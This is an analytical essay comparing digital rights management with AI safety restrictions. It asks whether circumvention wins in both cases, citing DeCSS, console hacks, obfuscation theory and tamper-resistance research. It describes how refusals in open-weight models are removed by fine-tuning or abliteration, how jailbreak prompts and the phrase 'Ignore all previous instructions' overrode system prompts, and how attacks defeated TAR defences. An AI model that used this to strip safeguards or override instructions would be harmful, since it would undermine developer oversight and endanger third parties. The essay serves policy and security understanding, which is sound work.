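# AI content restrictions and digital rights management: does circumvention have the advantage in both?

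## The two kinds of restriction and the argument that links them

A film on DVD plays only on players whose makers hold a licence for the disc's encryption. A downloaded language model may refuse to write malicious software, even though it runs on the user's own computer with no connection to its developer. In both cases, a company still limits what people can do with something it has handed over to them.

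Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that enforces a seller's limits on the use or copying of a digital work after delivery. "Copy protection" is an older and narrower term. AI developers usually call their own restrictions safeguards or guardrails, meaning any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. People circumvent, or defeat, both kinds of technical restriction, and critics of both have argued that those who do so have a lasting advantage.

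### Encrypted films and licensed players

DVD protection combines encryption, a contract and a device. The publisher encrypts the film so that nobody can watch it without a key. An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, licenses the encryption scheme to companies that make players and gives them keys. The licence binds each manufacturer to conditions, such as respecting the region codes that tie a disc to one part of the world. The player then decrypts the film within the limits its maker agreed to. Blu-ray works the same way with a newer encryption scheme. In an online shop, the licence can be a small file that comes with the film and lists what the buyer may do, such as watch it for 48 hours on one device. The playback software enforces those limits.

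Encryption normally keeps a message from outsiders, but in DRM the buyer is both the intended viewer and the person the seller wants to restrain. A film must be decrypted to be watched, so the buyer's player must contain a working key. This problem was central to a talk that the writer Cory Doctorow gave to Microsoft researchers in 2004.

### How developers restrict a model

An ordinary AI model has no such key. It consists mainly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to knobs and dials that set how the model processes information. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

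Developers first train a model to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities. Further training then shapes how it responds. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that, for safety, developers may supply examples of requests that break their rules, together with the replies they want. This refusal training adjusts the weights so that a refusal becomes the most likely reply to certain requests, but it generally leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

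CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal from West Point, makes the same distinction between ability and willingness: capability limits how much help a model could give, and guardrails and disposition determine how much a user gets. The journal reported a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which almost a third of responses to prompts about preparing terrorist activity gave meaningful help despite the guardrails.

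Developers also add restrictions outside the model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a review of exemptions from the American law against breaking digital locks, describes two of them. One is the system prompt, text that the provider adds to a user's request without showing it to the user. According to Wang and Göksel's *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, OpenAI used ChatGPT's system prompt before the 2024 presidential election to make it refuse general questions about U.S. voting procedures.

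The other layer is a filter that checks requests on the way in or answers on the way out. Some filters only look for banned keywords. Others use a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks text based on statistical predictions. In figures that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, a moderation tool from Nvidia blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests in a sample of 200, along with 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones.

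Providers also monitor accounts, and can slow down a user who sends too many requests or suspend one who keeps probing. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks partly because repeated failures led to account suspensions.

Data filtering works much earlier, by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This leaves less for anyone to unlock later. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found in joint research that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training.

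### Where the model runs

A developer's choice among these layers depends on who has the weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes the user's whole side of the exchange as sending a prompt and getting a response back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) compares the trade-offs of hosting a model and releasing it openly. The owner of a hosted model keeps control and can moderate its inputs and outputs, but users cannot verify its behaviour or be sure of their privacy, and the owner can change the model without asking them. Open release lets people run and modify the model themselves, but the creator loses direct control over its use and cannot enforce safety limits.

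Classifiers and account bans are therefore mostly safeguards for hosted models. A developer can ship a classifier alongside open weights, but the user can leave it switched off. As *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out, a safeguard for an open-weight model has to be inside the weights, because anyone can separate the weights from the software around them. Further training can still alter a safeguard built into the weights. Refusal removal means altering an open-weight model so that it no longer declines requests, and one family of methods for doing this is called abliteration.

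### The parts of the comparison

| Role | In DRM | In AI restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the limits | Seller | Developer |
| Lives under them | Buyer | User |
| What the limits cover | Film | Capability |
| What enforces them | Player | Model |
| How they fail | Crack | Refusal removal or jailbreak |

The analogy is weakest for the film and the player. With a DVD, the two are separate, and a successful crack yields a film that will play on any machine. In an open-weight model, the capability and the restraint on it are in the same file of numbers, so removing refusals produces another whole model, and the person who wants the capability still needs a computer able to run it. Open-weight models also have no approved player. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a law paper, notes that the software for running weights is fairly simple and that users can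 swap one program for another.

The locks also differ in kind. A DRM system opens for the right key, and American law similarly defines an access control as something that must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before it grants access. The U.S. Copyright Office found that AI guardrails do not meet this definition, since a nearly endless variety of prompts passes through them in ordinary use. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer what its safeguards should block, and the system processes it like any other prompt. (In earlier copyright proceedings, "jailbreaking" meant gaining access to a device's operating system to install software of one's own.) People can also get past guardrails by accident, which does not happen with Blu-ray encryption. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* gives the examples of putting a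 question in the past tense and customising a model for an innocent task.

The motives also differ. A film studio uses DRM to protect sales by preventing unauthorised copying. A company that publishes weights expects people to copy and share them, and objects only to certain uses, often because those uses could harm third parties. A hosted model is more like a film shown in a cinema than one sold on DVD, because its users never receive a copy of the model or of the mechanism that restricts it.

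Cheng and colleagues define a scheme that is much closer to DRM for models. People download a model and run it themselves, but it works properly only if the owner approves each query. The user sends the owner a cryptographic stand-in for the input. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key to turn it into a token, which the user gives to the model along with the input. With a valid token, the output must stay within a small distance, ε_utility, of the original model's output. With an invalid token, it must differ from that output by more than a larger distance, ε_robust.

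Simply putting a check in front of the model fails, because an attacker who has the file can find the check and delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check with the model's own computation, so that removing it would take as much work as training the model again. They show that this is possible in principle if a very strong form of program-scrambling exists for such models. They also prove that no version is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries, since the attacker can train a copy on the answers. Under their assumptions, the number of answers that suffices grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the complexity of the class of models, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate and δ is the chance of missing that target. Their first practical version offers only what they call "next-day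 security", combining fingerprints that identify a model with economic penalties.

A hardware variant ties the model to a secret key inside one device. Keeping the key secret is not enough here either, according to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), because an attacker might recover usable weights or keep querying the device. Ordinary open-weight releases have neither kind of lock and rely on refusal training, a licence and whatever the developer left out of the training data.

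### The argument, step by step

For all the loose joints, both contests can be fitted to one argument:

1. The restricted party holds the restricted thing and its lock.
2. Someone will break the lock.
3. The break spreads cheaply.
4. The seller or developer cannot recall the release.
5. Restriction therefore fails in the long run.

Much of the argument's force comes from the large number of people or attempts involved. Suppose each of n people who hold a protected work has an independent chance p of defeating the protection. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and there are five million holders, that chance is more than 99 percent. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, applies similar arithmetic to repeated attempts on a single model. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who makes a few thousand is nearly sure to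 succeed at least once. The weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent. If the protection is sound enough, everyone fails for the same reason, and a provider that suspends accounts can end a run of attempts early.

One successful break is enough if copies of the result spread easily. A 2002 paper by Peter Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft raised this concern about the "darknet", their name for all the networks and habits by which people share copied files. Altered AI models are spreading in a similar way. Michigan Public counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count doesn't measure how many people use them or for what, but it shows that users don't have to remove the refusals themselves. CTC Sentinel judges that guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model,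 and that releasing one may therefore be irreversible.

The conclusion depends heavily on what "fails" means. A studio may be satisfied with copy protection that lasts through a film's first weeks on sale, or that stops most buyers from copying but not determined ones. Neither level of protection would satisfy an AI developer worried about a single catastrophic misuse.

"When the restricted person also holds the lock" tests the first two premises, on possession and on the certainty of a break. "Why one successful break can serve everyone" examines how easily the results of a break spread. "Restrictions that stay on the provider's servers" covers hosted models, where the possession premise fails and the provider can withdraw or repair what it offers. It includes the dispute in which, by Goertzel's account, the US government would let Anthropic reopen its model Fable only if nobody could jailbreak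 it. "Whether delay counts as success" examines the conclusion, including the phrase "long run". "How a model's abilities differ from a copied film" tests an assumption behind all five steps, that a capability escapes restriction the way a film does.

### Who has compared the two

No single person can be credited with this argument. Few first-hand statements compare AI restrictions with DRM or copy protection, and most of those are about something other than refusals.

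Both fields came up together in the 2024 copyright review, when security researchers and academics wanted an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI systems. The organizations behind DVD and Blu-ray protection opposed them, worried that a broad exemption would cover disc players. They also argued that bypassing a model's guardrails does not change a person's access to the underlying copyrighted work, which makes guardrails different from the locks on their own discs. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended denying the exemption as unnecessary.

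The security engineer Alec Muffett cites the failure to control ripped music and films when he criticizes proposals for guarding model weights against theft. His comparison applies to leaks, and only indirectly to a model whose developer has published the weights and hopes the refusals will hold. Siegler's *Thoughts on "Open" Models* compares an open letter on open weights with Steve Jobs's 2007 letter against DRM on music. Music DRM disappeared from iTunes and the wider industry within two years of Jobs's letter. Siegler compares the two letters as corporate persuasion and does not compare the technical restrictions themselves.

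Comparisons with neighbouring fields are easier to find. Williams-King and colleagues liken safety training to the arms race in computer security, where a defender cannot stay ahead if new attacks take far less effort than new defences. By their account, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They expect attackers to keep winning until developers find more principled defences, which is close to the second premise. But their history of computer security includes a remedy that copy protection never had, which is to avoid a whole class of flaws by changing to a programming language that rules it out.

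Wang and Göksel describe all AI alignment as censorship and want people to develop ways around it, as people have for internet censorship. They observe that the layers closest to the user are the easiest to add and to circumvent. The parallel with internet censorship is good for motive and method but weaker for possession, because a reader behind a national firewall does not already have a copy of the blocked page.

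Others compare open-weight AI to open-source software. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) uses the history of open-source software to question claims that open weights will by themselves make AI democratic or accountable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the same comparison and adds that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, an argument that would be familiar to any opponent of DRM. The essay also accepts that, as a consequence, anyone who downloads the weights of a model trained not to hack can train it to hack again.

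## When the restricted person also holds the lock

The first premise is that the restricted person has both the restricted thing and its lock. Doctorow (2004) built his case against DRM on that premise in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, starting with a short lesson in ordinary cryptography.

Cryptography normally involves three parties: a sender, a receiver and an attacker who wants to read the message. In Doctorow's account, it has come to need fewer secrets over time. A Roman general had to hide the messenger, the message and the method of scrambling it. Radio let anyone with an antenna pick up the message, and a captured Enigma machine could reveal the method. A modern sender therefore assumes that the attacker already has the scrambled message (the ciphertext) and the method (the cipher). Only the key has to stay secret. It is short, and only the sender and receiver need it.

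In DRM, the receiver is also the attacker. The buyer gets the ciphertext on the disc, and the player has to contain both the cipher and the key. Doctorow concluded that every DRM system shares this weakness, however clever its designers are.

The buyer has the key, but whether they can extract it depends on how well the player hides it. Doctorow told his audience that DRM systems fall within minutes or days and rarely last months, but the DVD's copy protection, his main example, lasted about three years.

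### The keys on a DVD

In 1996, studios began selling DVDs protected by the Content Scramble System (CSS), which used three levels of keys. A title key encrypted the film, and a disc key encrypted the title key. The disc carried about 400 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Every licensed manufacturer received at least one player key, and the licensing body held the full set.

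A player used its own key to unlock one copy of the disc key, used the disc key to unlock the title key, and used the title key to decrypt the film. The owner never saw any of the keys. Blank discs sold to consumers generally could not be written to in the area that held the disc keys, so a direct copy would not play.

A living-room player kept its player key inside a chip, while a software player for a PC kept the key in a program that the owner could take apart, so its maker had to disguise the key. Xing Technology disguised the key in its software player badly. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program based on what they had learned from Xing's player. DeCSS went through the same steps as a licensed player, then saved the decrypted film to the hard disk as an ordinary video file. Its makers had signed no licence obliging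 them to respect region codes or limits on copying. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with breaking into a computer that, according to Doctorow, was his own.

CSS let studios respond to a leaked player key by leaving that player's entry off future discs, but discs already sold would stay exposed and honest owners of the player would be unable to watch new films on it. Within weeks, the programmer Frank Stevenson made that remedy almost irrelevant by showing how to recover a disc key without any player key. CSS keys were 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, but flaws in the cipher reduced the search to about 2²⁵, or 34 million, which a home computer of the time could finish in well under a minute.

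DVD protection therefore failed in two independent ways. A stronger cipher would have stopped Stevenson's attack, so Doctorow was wrong to say that flawed algorithms are not the reason DRM breaks. But even the strongest cipher would not have helped Xing, because its program had to contain a working key and ran on machines owned by the people it was meant to restrict.

### Refusal without a key

Refusal in an open-weight model is only a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the abilities it restrains, and the model has no ciphertext or hidden key.

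A developer trains a model's weights so that the model usually helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Someone who holds the weights can change them to any other values. The difficulty of circumvention therefore depends on how much work it takes to find values that remove the refusals but keep the model's abilities.

Ordinary refusal training is easy to remove. People adapt models by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a modest set of examples. Each step runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite earlier experiments in which a few such steps were enough to remove a model's refusals. Cutting out selected parts of the network also worked. Andy Arditi and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2024. They found that refusal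 in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, which makes it easy to disrupt without affecting much else.

Users can even weaken refusals by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and graded its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The average grade was 0.85 after deliberately harmful training, and still reached 0.35 after training on harmless material.

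An open-weight model's restrictions are easier to remove than a DVD's in one respect, because nobody has to extract a secret first. A film key is just a number, and the protection fails once someone knows it. The developer has an option that the studios lacked, because a model's weights might be arranged so that any change that removes the refusals with little effort also ruins the model. This is the goal of research on tamper resistance.

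### Training a model to withstand tampering

The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported safeguards that attackers could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", with some tests running to 5,000 steps. The conference version (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) reduced the claim to hundreds of steps, and most of its test attacks ran for 500.

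TAR's main use was to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons, with refusal as a secondary application. It starts by scrambling the model's internal representation of dangerous material, an approach that researchers call unlearning. It then rehearses being attacked. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous knowledge has returned. It adjusts the original weights to make that attack less successful, and repeats the cycle 750 times. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

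λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still useless on the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, still handles ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to the original's. The two λ values balance these goals. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set the λ for resistance to four times the λ for retention.

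The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. Models trained that way learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. TAR instead rewards the model for being as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, and in training this held up throughout the simulated attack.

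Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous expertise. A model that guessed at random would score 25 percent. RMU in the table below is an earlier unlearning method.

| Defence | Biosecurity score before attack (%) | Average after 26 attacks (%) | Score on other subjects before attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
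| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

TAR was a large improvement on RMU on average, but it lowered the model's score on other knowledge by more than 12 points. Four of the 26 attacks still brought the biosecurity score back to 60 percent or more, and an attacker can choose which attack to use. TAR helped much less when the team applied it to refusals. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on the tampered TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent on a tampered model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

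Qi and colleagues then reran three of the original biosecurity attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. TAR's published results fell within the range they observed, but the best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score.

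An attacker needs only one successful run. If a defence defeats an attack four times out of five, someone who tries ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. As in the previous section, this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is fairly reasonable here because each run starts from the same file with fresh randomness. The attacker also works on their own machine, where no provider can notice the attempts and suspend an account.

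The tests also cast doubt on whether TAR had removed any knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model only on the biology text it was meant to retain, which contained none of the suppressed material. Much of the suppressed knowledge came back, so it must still have been in the weights. An early release of the TAR model scored above 45 percent without any tampering when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed that problem but was overcautious about harmless biology.

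Part of TAR's protection seems to have come from the first steps of an attack, when the defended model's weights shifted so far that training broke down. According to Qi and colleagues, standard ways of stabilizing training were enough to overcome this. Despite the change in L_TR, TAR still partly shared the weakness of the earlier methods.

Doctorow's talk cites a principle he called Schneier's Law, after the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, which holds that anyone can design a security system that they themselves cannot break. The only useful test is to let other clever people try. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between developers' and outsiders' results in research on tamper resistance. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when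 other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues have since made the outside tests more systematic. They attacked 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama with published defences, in nine ways and searched through 40 variants of each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its general-knowledge score. The most effective attack on each model produced a grade above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst grade by 0.12, but the TAR model answered only about 18 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93 in a preliminary test, so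 size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

The defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its training examples harmful. With careful tuning, a defence called Booster then cut the grade on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the grade never fell below 0.82 with either tuned defence.

Results like these might justify a narrower promise. Qi and colleagues compare it to safe ratings, in which a TL-15 label means a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model could carry a similar rating for resistance to accidental damage or casual tampering. But the equivalent of 15 minutes is very cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight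 model with enough data and training, and that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing power, but nobody knows how much bigger.

There is also a theoretical limit to how much protection a safeguard in the weights can give, because an attacker with enough money could train an unrestricted model instead. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who can spend a large share of the model's original training cost. Current defences fall far short of that limit. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out fundamental limits on defences that try to slow down how quickly further training takes effect, and recommends cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture as more promising directions. Data filtering, as already noted, has resisted retraining much better.

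For refusals in models with published weights, the evidence for the second premise, that someone will break the lock, is about as strong as it can be for an empirical claim of this kind. The best counterexamples to the premise come from hardware.

### Consoles that held for years

A games console is a DRM system that the buyer owns, can keep for years and can open with a screwdriver. By Doctorow's reasoning, its DRM should not last long.

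Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the first break of the console's deepest security layer became public in 2026, about 12 years later. Microsoft had stopped making the console in 2020, so this layer outlasted the console's time on sale.

The Xbox One has a separate security processor that checks the system's software before letting it run. The checks begin with about 19 kilobytes of code built permanently into the chip, small enough for engineers to review thoroughly. Microsoft protected and signed the layers above it separately and kept changing the keys. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that, because of this, an attacker who broke one version of the software could not decrypt or run later updates and games. In contrast, a CSS player key opened every disc that carried an entry for it.

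The researcher Markus Gaasedelen eventually got through by disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments, which made it skip some of its own checks. Even after extensive tuning, only about one in 10,000 attempts succeeds, according to Semiconductor Engineering. A successful attack gives the attacker control of every layer of the console and the ability to decrypt its games, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Microsoft cannot repair the flaw, because it is in the silicon. But the attack works only on the original version of the console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

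The Xbox One is a serious problem for the claim that possession soon leads to a break. Its owners had everything that Doctorow's attacker has, including unlimited time and privacy, yet these advantages barely helped them for 12 years. Weak demand may partly explain this. Microsoft let owners run their own software in a developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available for PCs, so fewer skilled people had a reason to attack it.

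Other recent consoles have not lasted as long. Sony released the PlayStation 5 in November 2020. Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, describes its first big jailbreak (in the older sense of the word, applied to a device), which arrived in September 2026 and let practically any PlayStation 5 running the affected software play games without payment. Sony has responded with several updates. Nintendo's Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025 and lasted about 16 months before someone reportedly jailbroke it with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*. Mirchandani cautions that it isn't a one-click hack.

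*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) argues that AI tools now let unskilled people undermine the whole idea of a locked-down console. Two breaks in two months are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the PlayStation 5 was nearly six years old. Still, the Xbox One held out when this kind of attack required rare skills and months of patient work. If AI supplies more of both, an equally good design may not last as long.

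Doctorow anticipated the appeal to hardware. He told anyone in the room who was thinking of locking the secrets on the circuit board and covering them with epoxy to put their hand down. But his reason, taken from the darknet paper, was that films would leak out somewhere and spread. That is an argument about copying, and it gives no reason to think a well-made chip must fail.

### Secure chips for models

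A developer could try to protect a model as Microsoft protected its games, by distributing the weights in encrypted form so that only an approved chip could decrypt and run them. Users would have the model on their own premises but could not alter it. Casper and colleagues call one version of this hardware locking. They note that the specialised equipment would be expensive and the infrastructure would have to keep up with a fast-changing field, and they expect hardware locking to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

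Hardware locking works only if the developer never publishes the weights in readable form. It is therefore an alternative to open release, and Casper and colleagues do not count a hardware-locked model as open-weight in the usual sense.

Protecting a model would also be harder for the chip than protecting a console. Microsoft's security rested on 19 kilobytes of code that never had to change. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and have to move constantly between memory and processors while the model runs. Microsoft could also change its keys with each update, so a partial break became less useful over time. If someone extracts a model's weights even once, that model can run without the chip from then on.

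Many server chips have a protected mode meant to keep a customer's data secret from whoever runs the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this mode in current Intel and AMD processors. They extracted secret keys with less than $1,000 of equipment connected to the memory. The manufacturers generally do not promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine. A cloud customer may be able to accept that exception, but the protection is no use to a developer whose opponent owns the computer, because that opponent has physical access.

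Casper and colleagues consider two other arrangements. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some layers of the model on its own server and gives the user the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers do not yet know how much a developer would have to hold back to make this hard. The two parts of a language model also have to exchange data for every word or word fragment it generates, which slows it down. The other option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user could run an encrypted model but would need the developer to encrypt each input. No weights would be exposed, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. The Llama model in the TAR tests has 8 billion and is small by current standards.

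### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

If the chip cannot protect the secret, software obfuscation might. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand or usefully alter its internals. Xing needed something like this for its player key, and the scheme by Cheng and colleagues in the previous section needs a strong form of it to bind a permission check to a model.

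*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a 2001 paper by Boaz Barak and six colleagues, proved that no ideal obfuscator can work for every program. An ideal obfuscator would turn a program P into a scrambled version O(P) that does the same thing without being drastically slower. Whatever someone could efficiently work out from the code of O(P), they could also have worked out by feeding inputs to P and looking at the outputs.

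The core of the proof uses two small programs that share two long secret numbers, α and β:

- C(x) outputs β if x = α, and 0 otherwise.
- D(P) takes another program P as its input, and outputs 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost certainly see only zeros, because the chance of guessing α is negligible, so C will look the same as a program that always outputs 0. Someone who has the code of both programs, however badly scrambled, can give C to D as an input. D will output 1, which shows that C does not always output 0. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled programs still have to work. Having the code can therefore reveal something that sending inputs almost certainly would not. Barak and colleagues also combined the two programs into one with the same property.

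This is the closest thing to a mathematical version of Doctorow's argument, but it is easy to overstate. Barak and colleagues ruled out a universal obfuscator by constructing programs that defeat it, but they did not prove that a DVD player or a language model is one of those programs. Cryptographers have since found ways to obfuscate some simple programs, such as password checkers. If Cheng and colleagues' scheme needs sealed-box protection, its designers will have to get it from some special property of neural networks, since no general method can exist. Nobody has shown whether that is possible.

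The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that do the same thing, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied mathematical assumptions. The technique remains far too slow for a large neural network, and it isn't guaranteed in general to hide a key inside a program. The 2001 impossibility theorem doesn't apply to sealed hardware, because it assumes the attacker has the complete code, which a good chip is designed to prevent.

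Even a perfect obfuscator would solve only part of an AI developer's problem. If one existed for language models, and a developer used it to seal the refusals and a classifier into a downloadable model, users could no longer usefully edit the weights. But they could still try unlimited prompts in private, looking for a jailbreak. The developer could not see these attempts, suspend anyone for making them, or, once one succeeded, repair the copies already downloaded.

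## Why one successful break can serve everyone

Few of the people who used DeCSS to copy a DVD could have worked out the disc's encryption themselves. They didn't need to, because three people had already written the program and anyone could download it. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, generalizes this pattern into a model of copying. The model supports two premises of the argument, that breaks spread easily and that nobody can recall one after its release. It assumes a third, that someone will break the protection.

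### The darknet model

Biddle and colleagues started from three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed work will get it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

The resulting network is called the darknet. Until the mid-1990s, it consisted mostly of friends handing each other tapes and floppy disks. A copy could take days or weeks to arrive, and nobody could search beyond their own circle, until the internet removed both limits.

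The paper gives reasons for the first assumption but no proof. Its reasons are that some users, possibly experts, would overcome any protection, that some works would leak before anyone protected them, and that people had already broken every copy-protection scheme for software. The Xbox One, which went on sale 11 years later and remained unbroken for about 12 years, does not fit the assumption well.

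A darknet needs five things to work well. The right-hand column below applies the same list to altered AI models.

| Need | Music and films around 2002 | Altered AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A way to put works in | Copying software | Refusal removal |
| A way to carry copies | Peer-to-peer networks | Model-sharing sites, BitTorrent |
| Devices that can use them | Any PC | A computer with enough memory |
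| A way to search | Napster's index, web search | Model-sharing sites |
| Storage | Users' hard disks | Model-sharing sites, users' disks |

Copy protection affects only the first need. It can delay the arrival of an unlocked copy but has no effect on one that has already arrived.

Both an unlocked work and the tool that unlocks it can spread. Biddle and colleagues call a protection system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if knowledge gained from defeating it on one device lets people defeat it on all the others. Their model case was CSS. If a system is strong in this sense, people have to break into each device separately, but a single opened device can still release unlocked films that play anywhere. In Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), the computer scientist Edward Felten called this second danger "break once, infringe anywhere". Consoles are less exposed to it than discs,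 because a copied game still needs a machine that will run it.

How much one successful break matters depends on how quickly and widely copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective if sharing were instantaneous and reached everyone, while even a weak system would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. They suspected that the design of the DRM system mattered less than whether the darknet had a global index, and they called for measurements of how quickly works spread through different networks.

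### An illustration with 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people own a protected work and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the protection. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. On average, 10 will succeed. Only those 10 benefit if nobody shares, but all 100,000 can benefit if everyone can find and copy an unlocked version.

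Now suppose people share only within isolated groups of 100 friends. About 10 of the 1,000 groups will include someone who succeeds, so about 1,000 people benefit. The second row of the table shows what happens if the seller makes the lock ten times harder to break.

| Each person's chance of success | Average number who benefit without sharing | With isolated groups of 100 | With everyone connected |
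|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 99,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 63,200 |

Breaking up the network cuts the number of beneficiaries by 99 percent, while the much stronger lock cuts it by 37 percent. The lock becomes more important once the expected number of successful breakers falls well below one. If each person's chance were 1 in 10 million, the chance that anyone succeeded would be only 1 percent, and the network would usually have nothing to distribute.

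The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but all 100,000 people are attacking the same design. Suppose the design is equally likely to be unbreakable or to have a flaw that gives each person a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking it. The average person's chance is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one person succeeds drops to about 50 percent. Another million attackers would barely change that figure, because the remaining uncertainty is whether the design has the flaw.

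Links between attempts can also help attackers. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, from a series of posts by a Princeton University policy centre on the encryption of high-definition discs, describes economies of scale in extracting keys. Someone who has found the keys to a few discs knows where to look on the next one, and can eventually automate the search. When attempts are linked in this way, the first break may be less certain than the formula suggests, and later ones much easier. There is little doubt that refusal training in open-weight models can be undone, since researchers have removed refusals from nearly every such model they have seriously attacked.

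### DeCSS, a disc key and a leaked model

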